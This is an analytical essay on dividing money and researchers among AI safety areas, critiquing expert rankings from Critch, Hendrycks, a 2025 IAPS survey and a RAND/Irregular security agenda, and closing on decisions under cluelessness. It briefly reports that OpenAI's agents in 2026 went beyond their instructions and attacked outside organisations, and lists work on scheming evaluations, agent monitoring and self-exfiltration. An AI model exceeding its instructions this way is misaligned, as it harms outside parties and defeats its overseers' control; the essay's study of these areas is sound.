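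Each of the 30 followed advice that would have been correct if only one person had followed it. They could avoid most of the loss by choosing one after another and announcing their choices. If they can't communicate, each could toss a coin to choose between B and C. The problem is worse in real careers because training takes time. People who start learning about a neglected area this year may all arrive after it has filled up, and counts of researchers come out even later.

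A single large funder can do the same thing. The first unit in C is worth 0.4, but 100 units there are worth $2\ln(105/5)$, or about 6, not the 40 that multiplying by 0.4 would give. A funder on that scale has to think about how best to divide its whole budget.

### Personal fit and comparative advantage

How well an area suits a person multiplies the value of each unit of their work. In the example, a person has to be 6.4 times as productive in A as in C before A becomes the better choice, and twice as productive in B as in C before B does. Both are possible, given 80,000 Hours' estimate of how much top performers outperform the median. Hendrycks and colleagues add that newcomers may achieve more on popular problems with obvious next steps than on neglected ones where nobody knows how to proceed. Even a popular area has neglected problems, such as defending models against unforeseen kinds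 of attack.

The best area for a researcher also depends on what other people can do. Suppose an experienced researcher would produce 10 units of good a year in evaluations and 8 in theory, while a recent graduate would produce 6 and 2, and each area has room for one of them. Together they would produce 12 units if the experienced researcher takes evaluations and 14 if she takes theory. She should therefore do theory, even though she is better at evaluations, because her lead over the graduate is larger in theory. This is called comparative advantage. It applies only if the graduate would actually take the evaluations post, since otherwise she would produce 8 units in theory instead of 10 in evaluations, with nothing from the graduate to make up the difference.

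The usual advice to "do what you're best at" leaves this out. But a person who can't predict what colleagues will do may have little else to guide the choice, though people often misjudge their own fit before they have tried the work.

### How two funders have divided their money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding together, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Biosecurity got $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025, and more than $150 million in the part of 2026 before the announcement. AI work got about five and a half times as much as biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025. The proportional rule recommends a constant ratio for a growing budget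 if the starting division was right, but the ratio could just as well have stayed constant out of habit.

The division of funding within AI safety is harder to establish. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from the research training programme MATS, says Coefficient Giving's technical team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, which would be a little over two fifths of that year's $351 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted only about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, or 7% of that year's total. Transformer defined its category narrowly, so the two shares don't show a sixfold change in priorities.

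Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for spending more now. It thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and it expects a wave of new philanthropic money, which organisations will use better if they have had time to hire and plan. If the second reason is right, present grants make future grants more valuable. Most of its AI teams focus on a theme and hedge across possible arrival dates for transformative AI, while one plans specifically for an early arrival.

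It also says that staff time limits what it can do more than money does. The allocation rule then has to apply to grantmakers' hours, and by that measure a large grant to a trusted group looks better than many small ones. Its recent grants fit this: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, over $70 million for Redwood Research, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

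UK AISI opened a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields from mathematics and learning theory to economics and cognitive science. The fund had £27 million available, and individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. By comparison, UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, for protecting infrastructure and other social systems.

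Its reasons are close to the marginal reasoning above. The institute says it deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. In Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), Irving, the institute's chief scientist at the time, called alignment under-resourced. For another programme, the Challenge Fund, UK AISI asks applicants for research that wouldn't happen without its money.

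Funding many small teams also makes sense if approaches to alignment are substitutes, because several attempts are worth most when they don't all fail for the same reason. In the government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese of OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million to the project, argues for independent teams that test different assumptions and approaches. One organisation with $160 million can run experiments that none of the 60 teams could afford, but its researchers are more likely to share a mistaken assumption.

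An area that was underfunded in 2025 may no longer be underfunded. The grant to Resolution alone is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. The February press release promised a second round of the project that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. A donor who assumed that the shortage would continue, or that the second round would happen, would have misjudged how much alignment work others would fund.

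Estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* imply that Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of the listed money in 2025 and may supply a little over half in 2026, though the estimates include some double counting. Other funders have narrower roles. The bulletin describes Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, as concentrating on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. An industry-backed fund chose areas much closer to present products. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants, worth over $5 million in total, from funding calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, agent evaluation and synthetic content.

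EA Funds set up its Transformative AI Fund for small, early projects. It expects most of them to achieve little and a few to succeed enormously. Comparative advantage supports having a separate fund for these projects even if Coefficient Giving's staff would be better at judging them. Evaluating a $50,000 grant takes time those staff could use on a $50 million one, so if a small fund with less experienced staff takes over the small grants, both funders can do more good.

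## Published rankings and how reliable they are

Someone who doesn't want to estimate the marginal value of every area from scratch can consult published rankings of AI safety or security work, at least four of which have appeared since 2020. Two record the judgement of a few researchers, and two average the ratings of larger panels.

### Scores from individual researchers

After about two years of work on *ARCHES*, Critch scored his ten areas separately on how much each helps existential safety and how much a person worried about extinction would learn from it. He included only areas where groups of researchers were already publishing.

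| Area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 |
| Robustness to changing conditions | 1 | 4 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 |

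The helpfulness scores are for typical work in an area, and the best work may be worth far more. Critch gives agent foundations only 3 because a better theory of decisions could also help advertisers control public opinion. But he thinks work in the area aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful, so the 3 isn't a good reason to drop a project of that kind.

Critch gives a score of 2 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems that interact, because he expects companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines. He sees the most promise in research on cooperation between separately trained systems, but even that could help machines cooperate in ways that shut people out.

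Critch didn't score tractability, so his table can't show how much progress one more researcher would make. Readers can't work this out from his neglect scores either, because some of them already include a judgement of the area's value.

Hendrycks and his co-authors did rate all three factors. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* presented their list of problems to an academic audience in 2021, and a 2022 post in the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, by Hendrycks and others, went over many of the same problems from the standpoint of existential risk. The post covers only problems that suit experiments in machine learning and that people can study without making AI more capable in general. Each problem gets one to three dots per factor, shown here as numbers for five of them:

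| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness (getting models to avoid gaining more power than they need) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honest AI (getting models to assert only what they hold to be true) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Robustness against attackers | 3 | 1 | 2 |

All five have the highest score for importance, so they can differ only in the other two columns. The size of the difference depends on what a dot means. Multiplying the dot counts gives 9 for automated moral philosophy and 6 for robustness, which makes the first one and a half times as good. If each dot instead stood for a factor of ten, it would be ten times as good. The post doesn't define the dots precisely enough to show which reading is right.

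The post's reasons for its ratings are more useful than the dots. Robustness gets 3 for importance because one AI system may have to pursue a goal while another scores how well it does, and a capable optimiser will find and exploit any weaknesses in the scoring system. The area gets 1 for neglectedness because many people work on it. But the post lists some neglected parts, such as unforeseen kinds of attack and the robustness of very large systems, which academics can't afford to study.

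The post raises an objection to power-averseness that the ratings leave out. Models that avoid power would be less useful in war, so an army would hardly want them unless its rivals had agreed to the same limit. A problem could therefore score well on all three factors and still lead to a method that nobody adopts.

### The 2025 survey

The largest ranking is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It divides technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, grouped into 20 categories, and leaves out governance. The team based its list of areas on a published review of safety problems in large language models, then revised it with about 15 experts.

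O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers that the team had picked as examples of work in each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded. Each chose one or more categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them. That produced 546 assessments, or about five per area.

Respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

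- Importance: solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra targeted investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, which left 76. These are the top five, with the number of ratings in brackets:

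| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents built on language models | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
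| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The top-ranked area is forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow. One respondent worried that this research would also help people build more capable AI, which might cancel out the safety benefit. According to O'Brien and colleagues, six of the top ten areas are about evaluating dangerous capabilities. Theories of why deep learning works ranked near the bottom.

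Some areas scored well on importance but poorly on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues list the nine with the largest gaps:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank by promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of reasoning in language models | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
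| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 |

Most of these are security engineering. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them has the model. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep weights and data secret even while the model runs. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to reveal what it knows. Iterated distillation and amplification uses weaker systems to help train stronger ones by splitting hard tasks into easier parts.

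Access control ties for third in importance among the 76 areas but ranks 44th overall. That rank could be right for a funder with $10 million but wrong for a government with $500 million. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger and longer programmes for some of this security work.

### A few ratings decide the order

Only three people rated the importance of the winning area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had chosen "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the average would have fallen to 4.67 and the promise score to 19.8, putting the area third. If one had chosen "neutral", the area would have come sixth. Eight of the top fifteen areas had only three or four importance ratings.

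More ratings make the scores more precise, but not enough to settle the ranking. Oversight of agents had nine ratings on each question and was among the five areas where experts agreed most. Its promise score has a standard error of about 1.4, calculated from the published variances and assuming that errors in the two averages are independent. Two standard errors either way gives a range from roughly 17 to 22.5, which includes every score from first place to sixteenth. The calculation also assumes that the respondents were a random sample of experts, but they weren't, because about nine in ten of the people invited didn't take part.

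O'Brien and colleagues say that their top fifteen contains only areas that average at least 4 on both questions. But two of the fifteen have lower tractability averages. Safety in multi-agent interactions, ranked 11th, has 3.86, and mechanistic understanding of reasoning, ranked 12th, has 3.50. Exactly fifteen areas do meet the standard, but two of them are outside the top fifteen, namely communication protocols and transparency between agents (16th) and pluralistic value alignment (19th). The printed list seems to be the fifteen areas with the highest promise scores. As a result, mechanistic understanding of reasoning appears both among the most promising areas and among those too hard for the budget.

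A less visible problem is that different people rated different areas, so nobody had to say whether, for example, biological-weapons evaluations matter more than interpretability. Each group rated its own field, and the groups may have used the scale differently. If an area's two true averages are both 3.5, its promise is 12.25, which would rank about 50th. If generous raters add a point to each average, its promise rises to 20.25, which would rank second.

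Not everyone seems to have promoted their own work, since the three people who rated research on loss landscapes, a branch of deep-learning theory, gave it an average importance of 2. But some respondents were probably more optimistic about their own fields than others, and the survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check who had rated what. They also report that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. This is less encouraging than it seems, because one would expect it from people who had chosen to work on these areas.

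### What the promise score measures

Multiplying the two averages treats the answers as quantities, although they only record strength of agreement. A 4 on importance doesn't mean twice as much risk reduction as a 2. If two people "strongly agree" that an area would significantly reduce risk, one might be thinking of a one per cent cut and the other of a fifty per cent cut.

The numbers assigned to the ratings can change the ranking a lot. The security agenda discussed below converts ratings from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, on the view that a 5 means about ten times as much as a 4. Applying that conversion to importance but not tractability would move mechanistic understanding of reasoning from 12th place to second, because all three of its importance ratings were 5s. The survey alone doesn't show which scale is closer to what respondents meant.

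The score also has no separate factor for neglectedness, but the tractability question was about what a fixed sum would achieve. A careful respondent would already have allowed for crowding when answering it, so a separate factor would count crowding twice. However, the survey had no question about whether somebody else would pay for the work anyway. O'Brien and colleagues call dangerous-capability evaluation underfunded relative to its importance, but none of the ratings measured its funding. Their direct evidence is that five of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities wrote that a lack of funding for talent was the main bottleneck.

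Because importance is measured with a threshold, an AI accident that kills 101 people and one that kills everybody both count as severe harm. The ranking therefore suits a funder who wants fewer severe accidents better than one who wants to prevent extinction. The two goals overlap for work such as biological-weapons evaluations, but they lead to different choices when a funder cares mainly about dangers that could kill billions of people.

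One of the recommendations doesn't follow from the ranking. IAPS's *Expert Survey* summary recommends that funders with less than $10 million support capability evaluations, multi-agent work and "scalable oversight tools". Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly, and the areas listed under it rank between 32nd (debate) and 69th (training on feedback from other AI systems). IAPS may have meant monitoring agents, which ranked fourth. A funder who read only the summary could easily pay for the low-ranked work instead.

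### The 2026 security agenda

The research organisation RAND worked with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, to rank projects that would make AI more secure. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues interviewed five experts and then drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society suggested more projects and rated each one's importance for AI security. The final list had 68 projects.

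Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for existing efforts of a serious size. Gekker and colleagues combined the three inputs:

$$\text{cost-effectiveness}=\frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort}\times(\text{existing efforts}+1)}.$$

The table gives the five projects with the highest importance and then the five with the highest cost-effectiveness.

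| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Research on AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | 0.12 |
| Hub of security guides and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 |
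| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-level security testing by mock attackers | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Plans for responding to AI security incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |

The two lists hardly overlap. Auditing protocols were the only project in both top tens before Gekker and colleagues merged some related entries. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the most cost-effective projects are foundations the field lacks, such as shared resources, while the most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. For example, one person could start writing guides next week, but adopting a national deterrence strategy requires a government.

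The formula makes this split almost inevitable. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which combines effort and existing work. It is about 4 for the hub, 21 for auditing, 260 for the deterrence strategy and around 2,000 for confidential computing. The denominator therefore varies about five-hundredfold, while importance varies only about fivefold, so the cost-effectiveness list mostly reflects how easy and uncrowded the work is. Gekker and colleagues say that the count of existing efforts had the least influence of the three inputs, so the effort estimates, which came from seven people, probably had the most.

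Gekker and colleagues justify dividing by existing efforts plus one by sharing a project's value equally among everyone who attempts it. This gives the average value of an attempt rather than the value of one more, but logarithmic returns would lead to roughly the same factor, so the shortcut doesn't distort the ranking much. Counting all efforts as equal in size and missing private ones, which Gekker and colleagues acknowledge, distort it more. The formula probably overrates a second hub, because it only halves the score once one hub exists, while a second collection of the same guides might be worth almost nothing.

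### One expert can move a project a long way

The importance scores count a rating of 5 as 100 and a 4 as 10, so they depend heavily on how many people give the top rating. Gekker and colleagues publish the average and spread for each leading project, and the panel is small enough that readers can work out the ratings from these figures.

The hub's average of 8.75 can only come from 12 ratings that add up to 105 points, 100 of which came from one expert's rating of 5. If that expert had given a 4, the average would have been 1.25 and the cost-effectiveness about 0.33. The hub, ranked as the most cost-effective project in AI security, would then have missed the top ten. The incident-response plans, in fourth place, also had only one 5 and would have dropped out of the top ten if it had been a 4.

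The first-place ranking for importance is no more reliable. It went to the deterrence strategy, which had nine ratings, four of them 5s. If one of those 5s had been a 4, the strategy would have scored ten points lower and come seventh.

Gekker and colleagues warn that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings. There is still a good argument for it, because the projects may differ by factors of ten or more, and averaging plain numbers from 1 to 5 would hide that. But the scale is too steep for so few raters. A sample of twelve experts is too small to show reliably whether one in twelve or three in twelve of their colleagues would give a 5, and that difference nearly triples the score.

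The agenda also discloses a conflict of interest in detail. Irregular sells auditing and security testing, its researchers helped design the method, and auditing protocols and testing specifications came second and third for cost-effectiveness. RAND gave independent reviewers the full disclosure and had them look for bias. The workshop participants, not Irregular, supplied the importance ratings. These steps offer some protection, but the people who list the projects and write the scoring instructions can affect the result without rating anything.

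Gekker and colleagues leave auditing out of their list of the ten most cost-effective projects, and only an appendix explains that it ranked second. They list it under importance instead and give its place to background checks on staff, which ranked 11th. A reader who looks only at the cost-effectiveness list will miss the one project that did well on both measures.

### Where the rankings clash

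Critch gives preference learning 1 out of 10, while the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues gives value learning its top rating for importance. These ratings don't directly contradict each other because the categories differ. The 2022 post separates moral decision-making, which it rates 3 for importance, from learning people's preferences about tasks, such as which film or summary they like. It warns that the second kind of work makes models more capable. So Hendrycks might agree with a low score for much of what people call preference learning.

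Hendrycks and Critch do still disagree about how much it would help to teach AI systems human values. Hendrycks thinks AI systems with a grasp of morality would be far less likely to cause catastrophes. Critch expects much of the danger to come from interactions among many people, institutions and AI systems, and thinks that getting one system to understand one person would do little to reduce it.

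The table sets out some other comparisons. The survey's ranks are out of 76.

| Subject | Critch's helpfulness score | Hendrycks's importance rating | Closest areas in the 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 1 (changing conditions) | 3 of 3 (attackers) | 65th for adversarial robustness, 26th for robustness to underspecification |
| Preferences and values | 1 | 3 of 3 (moral decisions) | 19th for pluralistic value alignment, 43rd for better ways to elicit preferences |
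| Interpretability | 8 | | 13th for validating and applying methods, 60th for feature and circuit analysis |
| Multi-agent work | 2 (reinforcement learning) | | 7th for metrics and evaluations, 8th for security |
| Agent foundations | 3 | | 53rd for decision theory, 59th for embedded agency |
| Accountability | 8 | | Not ranked |

Interpretability is a broad category, and the work within it can rank very differently. Critch's score of 8 is for the whole category. In the survey, checking whether interpretability methods are reliable ranked 13th, while tracing the features and circuits inside a network ranked 60th. Feature analysis was also among the topics respondents disagreed about most. Someone who takes a job mapping circuits because interpretability ranks highly may be relying on a score for different work.

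Similarly, Critch's and the survey's scores for multi-agent research could both be right, because they cover different kinds of work. Critch gave a low score to research that makes groups of AI systems perform better, and the survey gave high scores to research that tests and secures such groups.

The survey doesn't rank accountability or any area under fairness, privacy and ethics, because too few people rated them. Most respondents worked on machine learning or computer science, and these subjects were outside their expertise. Critch gives accountability 8 and fairness 6, and the survey is not evidence against either score. A funder would be badly mistaken to treat these unranked areas as low-ranked.

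The conflicting ratings of robustness are harder to reconcile. Hendrycks rates the problem as important because unreliable scoring systems could leave a powerful optimiser unchecked. The four survey respondents who rated adversarial robustness gave it an average importance of 3.25. They may have been thinking of altered images, since the area is named "adversarial robustness to perturbations". But experts may also simply disagree, and four ratings are too few to tell which explanation is right.

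The rankings agree in places. The survey and the security agenda both rate confidential computing as very important and hard to achieve, and their assessments of protecting model weights are much the same. Agreement between two panels with different questions is better evidence than either panel alone. The two aren't fully independent, though, because Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research co-authored the agenda and gave O'Brien and colleagues feedback on the survey. Critch and the survey both rate agent foundations poorly, but the survey's question was limited to two years of funding, which counts against any area where results take longer.

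### Comparing two things at a time

A scale from 1 to 5 has a ceiling, and people may mean different things by each number. Pairwise comparison avoids both problems by asking for ratios. A judge might say that work A is three times as valuable as work B and that B is four times as valuable as work C, which implies that A is twelve times as valuable as C.

The judge can then compare A with C directly. If that ratio is 5, the judge's estimates are inconsistent by a factor of 2.4, and readers can see how much to trust them. A five-point scale provides no such check. However, the method is slow. Linking all 105 areas in the survey would take at least 104 comparisons from each judge, and comparing every pair would take 5,460. Few people know enough about both cryptographic hardware and moral philosophy to give a ratio between them.

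Nuño Sempere tried the method in 2022 with six researchers from the effective altruism community, who compared 15 very different research documents. Their estimates varied widely between researchers. Each researcher's estimates also changed depending on which document they used as the reference point, so the researchers didn't have stable ratios in mind. Comparing areas whose results don't exist yet should be harder than comparing finished documents that the researchers could read.

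The disagreement is useful to know about because averages on a five-point scale can hide it. Suppose one judge thinks A is worth 100 times as much as B, and another thinks B is worth 100 times as much as A. The geometric mean of their estimates is 1, which makes A and B look equally valuable. A funder should treat the disagreement as a sign that at least one judge is badly wrong, and might pay for further study before choosing.

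### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that Hendrycks directs, has used a different unit to compare programmes that bring people into the field. A quality-adjusted research year counts a year of research and adjusts it for things such as the researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic. In a simplified form,

$$\text{adjusted years}=\text{people}\times\text{years each}\times\text{ability}\times\text{relevance}.$$

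This formula is a sensible way to compare two programmes in the same area. If one course attracts more students and another attracts better ones, it shows which difference matters more. Dividing the result by cost gives adjusted years per dollar. A full model also has to allow for students who would have entered the field anyway.

It can't rank research areas, because the user has to supply the relevance of each area. In an invented example, one programme adds 20 people to robustness research and another adds 8 to interpretability, at the same cost and with people of equal ability working for the same number of years. With Critch's scores as relevance (1 for robustness and 8 for interpretability), the interpretability programme is 3.2 times as good. With the survey's promise scores (9.75 for adversarial robustness and 10.86 for feature and circuit analysis), the robustness programme is 2.2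 times as good. The choice of scores reverses the result, and neither set was meant for this purpose.

The simple formula also gives the thousandth researcher in an area the same value as the first. To account for diminishing returns, a user has to lower an area's relevance as more people join it. Anyone who compares large programmes using fixed weights will overrate those that put all their researchers in one area.

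### Has anyone checked a ranking against results?

None of the four rankings came with a test of whether its favoured areas did more good, and nobody seems to have published one since. The closest is the partial check on Critch's forecasts of neglect, which does not cover his helpfulness scores.

Importance may never be testable directly. If nobody uses AI to make a biological weapon in the next ten years, we still won't know whether evaluations prevented it. Tractability is easier to test. Respondents to the 2025 survey said what $10 million would achieve in two years, a period that ends between December 2026 and March 2027. O'Brien and colleagues also asked them which indicators would best measure progress. Somebody could find areas that received about that much money and ask judges who haven't seen the ratings how far each has advanced.

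An early result suggests that some of the tractability ratings are out of date. Respondents gave methods for making targeted changes to a model's behaviour an average of 3 out of 5, and the area ranked 67th. The AI agents that Chen and colleagues tested have since made large improvements on ten such problems at low cost. Almost none of the respondents would have assumed that agents could do this work. Progress in the area is now cheaper than the rating implies, but an extra human researcher may also add less because agents can do some of the work.

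The survey's respondents ranked the oversight of agents fourth, and within 18 months, in 2026, OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions and attacked outside organisations. These incidents show that the respondents had identified a real problem. They don't show that an extra $10 million of research would have prevented any of the attacks, or that the same money would have done less good in the area ranked 30th.

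Funders could collect better evidence while they spend. The survey's areas from sixth to sixteenth place are within 1.6 points of one another, far too close for so few ratings to separate. A funder who can afford only five of these eleven areas could choose them at random, then compare progress in the funded and unfunded areas after two years. Choosing at random would sacrifice little, since nobody knows which five are best. It would also prevent the bias that arises because funders tend to pick areas where they already expect success. Eleven areas are too few for a precise answer, but the comparison would provide some evidence.

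## Choosing when the goal stays undefined

Comparing funded areas with unfunded ones could show where researchers make progress, but it couldn't show whether they are progressing towards the right goal. Somebody who has thought hard about accidents, survival, suffering and the quality of the future may still not know which to aim for. People in this position can lack three kinds of knowledge:

- They may not know which target is right, and knowing everything a project will cause wouldn't tell them.
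- They may not know how research affects the target. In the model from *High risk, low reward* where value grows in proportion to time, a 10% cut in this century's extinction risk is worth 1,000 times as much if the risk is 0.02% per century as it is if the risk is 20%. The target is the same in both cases.
- They may not have thought of the outcomes that matter most, so they can't give them a probability or a value.

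People have proposed several rules for choosing under this kind of ignorance, and one invented example is enough to compare them. Target 1 is human survival, and target 2 is the prevention of extreme suffering. Area A is AI control, and area B is research on stopping AI systems from threatening one another. The table shows how much good one grant would do.

| | If target 1 is right | If target 2 is right |
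|---|---|---|
| Area A | 10 | 2 |
| Area B | 4 | 6 |

### Cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks whether anyone can judge an act by its total consequences. Suppose you help an old lady across the road. You delay a few strangers by seconds, and that changes which children some of them conceive. Everything those children and their descendants do is then a consequence of your help. These effects are almost certainly larger than the help itself. They are unlikely to cancel out, because the typical size of a sum of independent random effects grows with the square root of their number. So you can't be much more than 50% sure that helping had better consequences than not helping.

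Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it doesn't harm decision-making. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The two stories deserve equal credence (degree of belief), so they cancel out in the expected value, even though the actual effects don't cancel. A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

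In the complex cases, people have specific reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, but no clear way to weigh those reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetric, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

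One possible response is to use an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities when the evidence doesn't favor any one of them over the others. In the example, the chooser might only be able to say that target 1 has a chance between 0.3 and 0.7 of being right.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni's 2025 series *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* presents a more radical problem. Some important possibilities haven't occurred to anyone, and the ones that have are too vague to value. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" could mean that AI fills the reachable universe with paperclips or leaves 1% of it to humans.

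The third post, DiGiovanni's *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), sets out a way to calculate with such vague possibilities. An evaluator lists them, adds a catch-all for everything else, divides each into more specific versions, and gives each version a value. Because the evidence doesn't fix the probabilities of these versions, the evaluator works out each option's expected value under every reasonable set of probabilities. One option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under all of them.

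DiGiovanni tries this on AI control. He guesses that an intervention could change the chance that AI systems permanently seize power by −2 to +1 percentage points, because it might work as intended or might make AI companies complacent. He also considers what happens if AI doesn't take over, since a future run by malevolent humans might be no better. The total effect is positive on some estimates and negative on others. He says he pulled the numbers "out of thin air" to make the point that nobody has a good reason for narrower ranges.

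But the result depends on how wide the ranges are. DiGiovanni quotes Greaves and MacAskill, who doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one that implies work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. He thinks they underestimate how often such work could backfire. His main evidence is that altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good project look bad, or the reverse. That is a good reason to expect more such discoveries, but it doesn't show how wide the ranges should be.

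*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), an EA Forum summary of the argument, answers many objections. One, from MacAskill and others, is that unknown harms and benefits cancel in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that each new discovery is evidence about what remains undiscovered, so the two can't stay exactly balanced. When a commenter suggested updating in whichever direction the evidence points, DiGiovanni answered that it points in several. For example, people who like to act may notice more reasons for acting, while people who fear risk may notice more reasons against it.

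A harder objection is that people seem to manage in everyday life without foreseeing everything. Greaves points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children can have the same structure as her complex cases, and few people are paralysed by such choices. DiGiovanni thinks people can trust their judgement if they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. A funder who wants fewer crashes by self-driving cars may meet both conditions, but nobody has a record of success at improving the next million years. The argument is therefore much weaker against work on accidents than against work on the long-run future, although this doesn't make accidents the right target.

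If the argument succeeds, nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni adds that other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, would remain. He also thinks people could plausibly compare some actions if they had far more evidence and better models of the universe.

### Maximising expected value

The usual rule is to assign a probability to each target and choose the area with the highest expected value. If each target is equally likely to be right, A is worth $0.5\times10+0.5\times2=6$ and B is worth 5, so the grant goes to A. More generally, if $p$ is the probability that target 1 is right, A is worth $2+8p$ and B is worth $6-2p$, so A has the higher expected value whenever $p$ is above 0.4.

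The best objection is that the probability may be arbitrary. Someone who says 0.5 can seldom explain why it shouldn't be 0.39, which would send the money to B. A common reply is that people have to act, and whatever they do amounts to a bet. DiGiovanni accepts that they must choose but denies that this gives them an altruistic reason for their choice, which they could also make by tossing a coin.

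Another reply is that people who use precise probabilities make better decisions. DiGiovanni thinks this is circular, because it judges the decisions by a standard that already relies on precise probabilities. Forecasting records provide some independent support for the reply when it comes to near-term predictions, but very little when it comes to choosing between targets, because nobody has scored forecasters on which moral view is correct.

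Expected value is still useful if the chooser works out the probability at which the best choice changes before settling on their own estimate. Anyone whose credence in target 1 is clearly above 0.4 can fund A without deciding whether that credence is 0.5 or 0.6.

### Permitting any unbeaten option

A person whose credence could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 doesn't get a single answer:

| Credence in target 1 | A | B |
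|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.7 | 7.6 | 4.6 |

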